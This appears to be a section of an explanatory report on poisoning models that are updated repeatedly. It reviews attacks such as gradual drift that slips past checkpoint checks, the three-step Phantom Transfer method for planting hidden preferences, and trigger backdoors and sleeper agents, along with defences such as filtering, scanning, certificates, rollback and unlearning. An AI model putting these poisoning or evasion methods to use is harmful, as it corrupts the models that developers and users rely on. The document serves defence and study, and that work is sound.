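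In the practical version, the developer raises an alarm when a score is much higher than its recent average. The developer can't tell from a high score which of the two datasets is responsible, so they discard both updates and return to the checkpoint before them. This can discard a month of clean data along with the poisoned data.

With this check and a suitable penalty, Hu and Duan prove that the final error falls roughly in proportion to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned updates and T is the total. Small attacks can stay below the alarm threshold, but the effect of a fixed number of them shrinks as honest updates accumulate. The result gives no such reassurance against an attacker who poisons updates frequently. In the one-weight example, an attacker who adds exactly 2 at every update produces a score of zero, and one who adds slightly more each time produces only small scores. This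 method is weak against small steps, as is the 12-point check against the previous checkpoint.

In laboratory tests on two CIFAR image datasets, the researchers divided each dataset into 100 tasks and poisoned ten at random. The check detected every attack. On one dataset, accuracy stayed fairly stable under attack, so a developer monitoring only accuracy could have missed the poisoning.

These results come from settings very different from language models. The proof of the K²/T result assumes linear regression, in which predictions are weighted sums of the inputs, and an attacker who changes the answers in the training data but not the inputs. It also assumes one true set of weights that never changes, whereas a coding assistant has to keep up with new software. The attacks are meant to raise the model's overall error, so the theorems don't address backdoors that leave ordinary answers intact.

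The full check also requires storing about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ for a model with seven billion weights. Approximations can reduce this to a multiple of p. Hu and Duan argue that large networks sometimes behave like linear models during training, and that some developers train only a final linear layer. Cursor, however, says it adjusts all of Composer's weights.

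### Poisoning a robot's experience

In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (June 2026), Hu and colleagues also tested poisoning during updates, using simulated robots that learn from their own records. They attacked the robots' world models, which predict the results of the robots' actions. A robot with a slightly wrong world model can plan badly even though nobody has changed its goals.

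The attacker first searches for a world model that is close to the correct one but leads the robot to choose poor actions. They then alter some recorded outcomes so that normal fine-tuning moves the robot's model towards the harmful one. In the main simulations, the robot's model was trained on a million clean records and then fine-tuned on another 5,000 records, of which the attacker could alter up to 10%.

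The robot's average score fell in all 12 tasks, by 4% to 25%. The largest fall, from 637 to 478, was in a task where a simulated dog has to run. Random alterations reduced that score only to 607, so the choice of poison mattered a good deal. But in two other tasks, random alterations did more damage than the planned attack.

The altered records were hard to spot. In the dog task, they raised the average gap between the recorded outcomes and a clean model's predictions only from 0.051 to 0.052. The finished model's prediction errors rose more, from 0.052 to 0.064, but by then the robot was already using the model.

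This attacker has far more access than someone who publishes a web page. They can write to the fine-tuning data, for instance as an insider or through a compromised logging system, and in the main tests they also know the model's design and starting weights. The results for an attacker who doesn't know the exact weights are only preliminary.

Although the paper is about developers who fine-tune periodically, its main experiments cover a single fine-tuning. Repeated fine-tuning could help the attacker, who could poison each new set of records. It could also help the developer, because the robot's clean records would keep showing what its actions do, which directly contradicts the planted errors. Adding more clean records weakened the attack when the number of poisoned records stayed fixed.

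### Has this happened to a live language model?

None of these papers documents a poisoning attack over several updates of a production language model. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on continually learning systems as a topic for future research. The closest real-world cases in the NIST taxonomy involve Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, which aren't language models.

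The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. An investigator could recognise a gradual attack only by comparing successive checkpoints and tracing the changes to the data behind them. For most commercial chatbots, only the developer has the checkpoints and the training data.

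## Which defences work when new data keep arriving?

A developer that keeps every checkpoint and the data used to train it can defend against poisoning at several points in the update loop. It can control what it collects, filter the data, limit how far training moves the weights, test the new checkpoint, and undo an update that went wrong. Nearly all the evidence on these defences comes from laboratory tests with a single round of training.

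### At collection

A provenance record lists where each training example came from, when the developer collected it and which training runs used it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting advanced models from tampering, recommend keeping such records alongside filters. After finding one poisoned thread, the developer can use the records to trace everything else from the same account and every checkpoint trained on that material, but the records don't show whether an example is poisoned.

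Banerjee and Aarne also report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, by placing text in public code repositories that the model trained on. If they are right, this is a rare case of one outsider poisoning a released language model through the public web. But a chatbot with web search could also have read the text while answering a prompt, without having trained on it. DeepSeek could help settle this by checking its records for those repositories.

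Content hashes stop an attacker who swaps files on a lapsed domain, but they don't help against a forum thread that was poisoned from the start. Hashes can also protect the developer's own logs. In the robot simulations, the attacker altered recorded outcomes before fine-tuning. A hash made when each outcome was recorded would expose that change, unless the attacker also controlled the recorder.

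Delaying collection gives moderators time to remove bad posts, and taking snapshots in random order makes it harder for attackers to time an edit. A delay also slows a dynamic attacker, who has to wait longer to see whether the last poison worked. A month's delay would make the coding assistant's advice a month older. Delay would be a bigger problem for Cursor's reinforcement learning, which relies on reactions to the current checkpoint.

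A developer can also limit how much any account or site contributes. If an attacker needs 100 poisoned threads in one update and the developer accepts at most two threads per account, the attacker needs 50 accounts, which is inconvenient but would hardly stop an organised group. A limit per website is even less effective against someone who comments on thousands of other people's sites. Either limit also discards good answers from the experts who write most of them.

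### Trust filtering on live traffic

*WAPP* (2026) measures how well such checks on sources work for a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website. The firewall learns from live traffic what people normally type into each field and blocks anything else, so an attacker who slips hostile requests into that traffic can teach it to accept attacks. The measurements come from three test applications and simulated attackers, not production traffic.

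Without a trust filter, a small amount of poison was enough to defeat the rule learned for a username field. The rule blocked all ten attack inputs when the training traffic was clean. When about 0.2% of the training requests were poisoned, it let through 17% of the attack inputs on average. At 0.5% it let through half, and at 1% it let through all ten.

The filter combines seven signals, including whether an existing firewall had flagged the source, how many addresses sent requests to the same part of the site, and whether the requests were spread over at least 12 hours. The researchers tested it on 1,196 training requests, of which 116 were poisoned. If a is the share of attacks that get through and r is the share of learned rules that admit at least one attack, their resilience score is

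$$R = 1 - \frac{2ar}{a+r}.$$

The filter reduced a from 35% to 9% and r from 73% to 11%, which raised the score from 53% to 90%.

The most useful check was on content rather than sources. It allowed a special character in a field only if at least 90% of the values seen there contained it. A simulated attacker who used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours met the source requirements, but never got the chosen character into more than half of the values. Limiting requests per address contributed nothing in these tests.

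With the full defence at its default settings, the username rule blocked every attack at up to 10% poison, but also rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On a free-text comment field, the defence rejected every legitimate comment. Forum threads are also free text, and a filter that accepts only what nearly everybody writes would reject the first reports of a new security flaw.

### Before training

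Content filters check the examples themselves for signs of poison. *SCOUT* (2025), a defence for fine-tuned text classifiers, trains a small probe model on part of the data. It then measures how strongly each word pushes the probe towards a given class, averaged over many examples, and flags the words with the highest scores. A trigger word should score highly because the attacker has paired it with one class far more consistently than ordinary language would. However, because the cut-off is based on rank, the method will flag some words even when the data are clean, and it works only against attacks that use something like a trigger word.

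Some poison contains no suspicious words at all. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, made such a dataset in three steps:

1. They told a "teacher" model to love a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer everyday questions briefly.
2. They removed every answer that mentioned or hinted at the subject, using about 100 search patterns and another language model that knew how the attack worked.
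3. They fine-tuned a different "student" model on the remaining answers.

In one surviving example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." Student models trained on thousands of such answers still began to name the chosen subject when asked about their favourite things. The attack worked even when the teacher was Google's Gemma-3 and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share associations between subjects and subtle patterns of wording, but they haven't identified the patterns.

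They tested 11 defences that act on the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the exact subject after each of three treatments of the dataset. The informed judge was a language model given a full description of the attack, including its target.

| Planted favourite | 10% removed at random | Filtered by informed judge | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
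| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The judge and a filter based on word frequencies each flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples. Simpler versions flagged between 4% and 8% of a clean dataset, so the filters could barely tell poison from ordinary text. The same kinds of filter caught every example of a conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word. Paraphrasing helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the improvement marginal. It cut the Stalin result by three-quarters, and in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini it cut the Reagan result from 78% to 24%.

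But their main datasets were entirely poisoned. In a smaller test, the attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. No forum user could supply 40% of the coding assistant's data, but a company that sells complete datasets could, as could a poisoned checkpoint that writes synthetic examples for its successor. Filtering individual examples from such sources isn't enough, because the developer also needs to know which model wrote them.

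### During training

Robust training methods limit how much a small group of examples can change the weights. Differential privacy does this by limiting the effect of each record, and the check on consecutive updates does it by discarding whole updates.

*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) suggests a simpler defence. In one experiment, the researchers added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones to make models insert a chosen name, place, year or animal into creative writing. Developers often fine-tune a model only on its errors in predicting the answer, but the attack succeeded much less often when training also counted errors in predicting the instruction. This change is very easy to try, though the attacker could probably adapt by writing more or stronger examples.

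None of these methods establishes the most harm an attacker could do. That requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a stated amount of harm. Earlier certificates covered attackers who choose all their poison in advance, and Bose and colleagues extended the idea to dynamic attackers.

In their model, let ℓ(θ) be the harm done by weights θ, z the attacker's next data point, A the set of points the attacker may send, and θ′ the weights after the next update. Choose any function λ that gives a number for each setting of the weights. Then the long-run average harm is at most

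$$\sup_{\theta,\; z\in A}\;\Big\{\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z] - \lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

The proof works because the rises and falls in λ cancel out over a long run, so adding them to the harm at each step doesn't change the average. If this sum can never exceed some maximum at any step, the average harm can't exceed it either. It is hard to find a λ that makes the maximum small.

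Take a learner that estimates an average by moving a share η of the way towards each new number. Honest numbers average 10, the attacker supplies 5% of them and can send nothing above 20, and the harm is simply the estimate, because the attacker wants it high. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expression in braces becomes

$$0.05z + 0.95\times 10.$$

The largest possible value is 10.5, whatever the current weight. The long-run average of the estimate can't exceed 10.5 however the attacker reacts to the learner, though the estimate can be higher for a while.

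The formula applies to any learner of this type, but to use it a developer must be able to calculate the maximum. Bose and colleagues calculated it for estimating averages and for linear classifiers with two classes, with either added noise or a penalty on large weights as the defence. They left other learners to future work. For a language model, the calculation would have to cover every possible setting of billions of weights and every text an attacker might write. The developer would also need a reliable upper limit on the attacker's share of the data, and no such limit is available for the open web.

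### Before release

Standard capability tests are poor at detecting targeted poison. In the *PoisonForge* experiment, 11 of the 12 models inserted the attacker's content more than 70% of the time under their most vulnerable settings. Yet the poisoned models' scores on three common benchmarks differed from the original models' by only 1 percentage point on average, and the planted content appeared in less than 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

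The developer therefore needs to test specific behaviours, such as how often the assistant suggests weak encryption, and compare the results with those of a trusted older checkpoint as well as the previous one. As the drift example showed, a series of small changes can pass every comparison with the previous checkpoint. The older checkpoint must predate the attack, because a comparison can't reveal poison that both versions contain.

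It is also possible to compare two models without knowing which behaviour to look for. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a suspect model and a reference model that they assume is clean. They train the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score each new prompt x by the remaining difference, added up over the layers l:

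$$s(x)=\sum_l \left\lVert h_l^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)\right\rVert_2.$$

The reference model was trained to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, so prompts close to the trigger should produce a large difference between the two. In one test, obsessive talk about Harry Potter triggered the backdoor. A version of the score ranked the relevant groups of prompts near the top, with a ranking quality of 0.78 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of Anthropic's sleeper agent, whose trigger was a fixed string, the ranking quality was only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

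Haselhorst and colleagues included some trigger-related prompts in their test pool because they expect any large collection to contain similar ones. That expectation is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a meaningless string. The method also takes about as much computation as a short fine-tuning run, so a developer that updates its model monthly could use it more easily than one that updates every five hours.

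### Scanning for backdoors

Backdoor scanners try to recover the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on how backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, concentrate on the trigger regardless of the rest of the prompt, and respond to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner gets the model to output fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious phrases, tests how the model reacts to each, and ranks the likely triggers. It needs no further training or prior knowledge of the backdoor.

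*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. If Cursor released a new checkpoint of its Composer model every five hours and scanned each one, even a 5% rate would produce a false alarm about every four days, assuming each scan erred independently.

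Microsoft says that the scanner needs access to the weights, so it can't examine a commercial chatbot from outside. It also works less well on open-ended outputs, such as the insecure code an attacker would want from the coding assistant, which differs each time. The scanner relies on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of this in a backdoor they had trained, though their own method strengthened those signs.

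*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, with about 800 backdoored models of one billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no clean model to compare against. Three automated searches never found the attacker's trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks, which are other strings that made the model misbehave.

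A simple look-up did much better. It tried about 24,000 candidate strings on roughly 150 prompts each, ranked them by success, and found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger on the list. A defender who doesn't know the trigger could try every token one at a time, but the same vocabulary would give 576 million two-token candidates. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that many poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak, which could at least prompt a closer look.

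Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are also hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues could work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger in toy models, but failed in more realistic settings. Questioning the model directly is unreliable too. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a planted preference for Reagan, a judge noticed something odd every time, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

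A staged rollout gives the new checkpoint to a small share of users first, which limits the damage from whatever the tests missed. It is good at revealing general failures but can miss rare triggers. If a trigger appears in one request in 100,000 and the first stage covers 10,000 requests, the trigger has about a 10% chance of appearing during that stage, and somebody still has to notice the result.

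### After release

Some defences work even if nobody knows the model is poisoned. The coding assistant's developer could scan every suggestion for weak encryption and block any that use it, whether the cause is poisoning, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Banerjee and Aarne call this general approach AI control. It covers only the kinds of harm the developer has thought to check for.

Once the developer finds poison, the quickest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint. If poison entered the coding assistant in March and the developer discovers it in July, restoring February's weights takes only hours, but the assistant also loses everything it has learned from clean data since then. If the developer then retrains on the old data without removing the poisoned threads, the assistant will be poisoned again. Ratings and synthetic examples from April to June are also suspect, because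 they came from poisoned checkpoints. The developer needs the provenance records to decide which of them to keep.

Unlearning is meant to remove the effect of particular examples from a model's current weights without retraining. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, tested it on models that summarise documents. The attackers in their tests altered summaries in the fine-tuning data to make the model's own summaries hostile, toxic, inaccurate or biased, without a trigger.

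The method first looks for examples with an unusually strong effect on the model. For a training example i and a validation example v, the influence score is

$$I(i,v) = -\nabla L_v(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

which estimates how the loss on v would change if training gave slightly more weight to i. Here L is the loss on each example, and H describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. Calculating H exactly is impractical for a large model, so the researchers use an approximation. They check the most influential examples for signs such as a hostile tone or factual errors, then train the model in reverse on the suspicious ones, raising its loss on them instead of lowering it.

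In laboratory tests, this restored 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, using between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. Summary quality, measured by word overlap with reference summaries, hardly changed. But if poison had raised the share of hostile summaries by 40 percentage points, an 85% recovery would still leave an increase of about 6 points. When attackers designed their poison to avoid detection, recovery fell to between 78% and 82%. The abstract's figure of up to 96% refers only to how far the model writes its own sentences rather than copying from the document.

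In an update loop, that remainder could matter more than its size suggests, because later poison in the two-stage experiments seems to have strengthened a weak tendency left by earlier poison. The method also depends on clean validation data. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that a defender without any could use low-influence examples instead, but an attacker who writes low-influence poison would then get it into the trusted set. They tested only attacks without triggers, so their results don't show that unlearning removes a backdoor.

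### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some developers to deal with these problems. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety features in regulated products. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs are later fed back into it as input.

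The article doesn't name a technique or set an acceptable attack success rate. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary coding assistant, since writing code is not in itself a high-risk use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

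### Refusing unverified data

The simplest defence is to train only on data that somebody trustworthy has checked. No developer could check trillions of tokens by hand, so in pretraining this would mean giving up most of the web, and with it much of the model's knowledge of rare subjects and smaller languages.

For fine-tuning, the option is more realistic but still expensive. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the coding assistant's 50,000 monthly threads, the work takes about 4,200 hours a month, or 26 full-time reviewers. The developer could use fewer threads, but would then cover fewer libraries and learn about changes later. Giving up user reactions would also remove a useful source of training data. Cursor reported that users accepted a larger share of Tab's suggestions after it trained on their reactions.

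An assistant with fixed weights can use search to get some of the recent information it lacks, such as this month's documentation. A hostile page can still mislead it, but removing the page and its stored copies is easier than repairing poisoned weights. For facts that change quickly, search is usually safer than updating the weights.

A sensible compromise is to accept broad web data in pretraining, if clean fine-tuning follows, and to be much stricter about the small datasets used later. In laboratory tests, 50 to 100 bad examples in such datasets have been enough to poison a model. Checking these datasets has limits, though, since the Phantom Transfer examples looked harmless to the researchers who made them.

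| Defence | Best against | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Files changed after somebody recorded them | Poison present from the start | Rejects harmless changes |
| Delayed or random snapshots | Brief vandalism and well-timed edits | Posts that stay online | Older data |
| Limits per account or site | One very active attacker | Groups with many accounts | Loses prolific experts |
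| Trust filtering | Sudden bursts and unusual values | Poison that resembles typical data | Rejects unusual honest data |
| Content filters | Odd triggers and openly harmful examples | Phantom Transfer | Computing time and lost text |
| Certified training | Dynamic attacks on simple learners | Attacks on language models | Accuracy |
| Comparison with an old checkpoint | Gradual change in a tested behaviour | Untested triggers and older poison | Needs a trusted checkpoint |
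| Backdoor scanning | Fixed triggers with fixed outputs | Varied outputs and preferences without triggers | Needs the weights |
| Staged rollout | General damage | Rare triggers | Slower release |
| Output checks | Any known kind of harm | Harms that nobody listed | Blocks some good answers |
| Rollback and clean retraining | Any poison the developer can trace | Poison older than the restored checkpoint | Lost learning and computing time |
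| Unlearning | Influential poison without a trigger | Low-influence poison, and possibly backdoors | Some of the effect remains |
| Only verified data | Most attacks by outsiders | Dishonest suppliers and hidden signals | Freshness, coverage and staff time |
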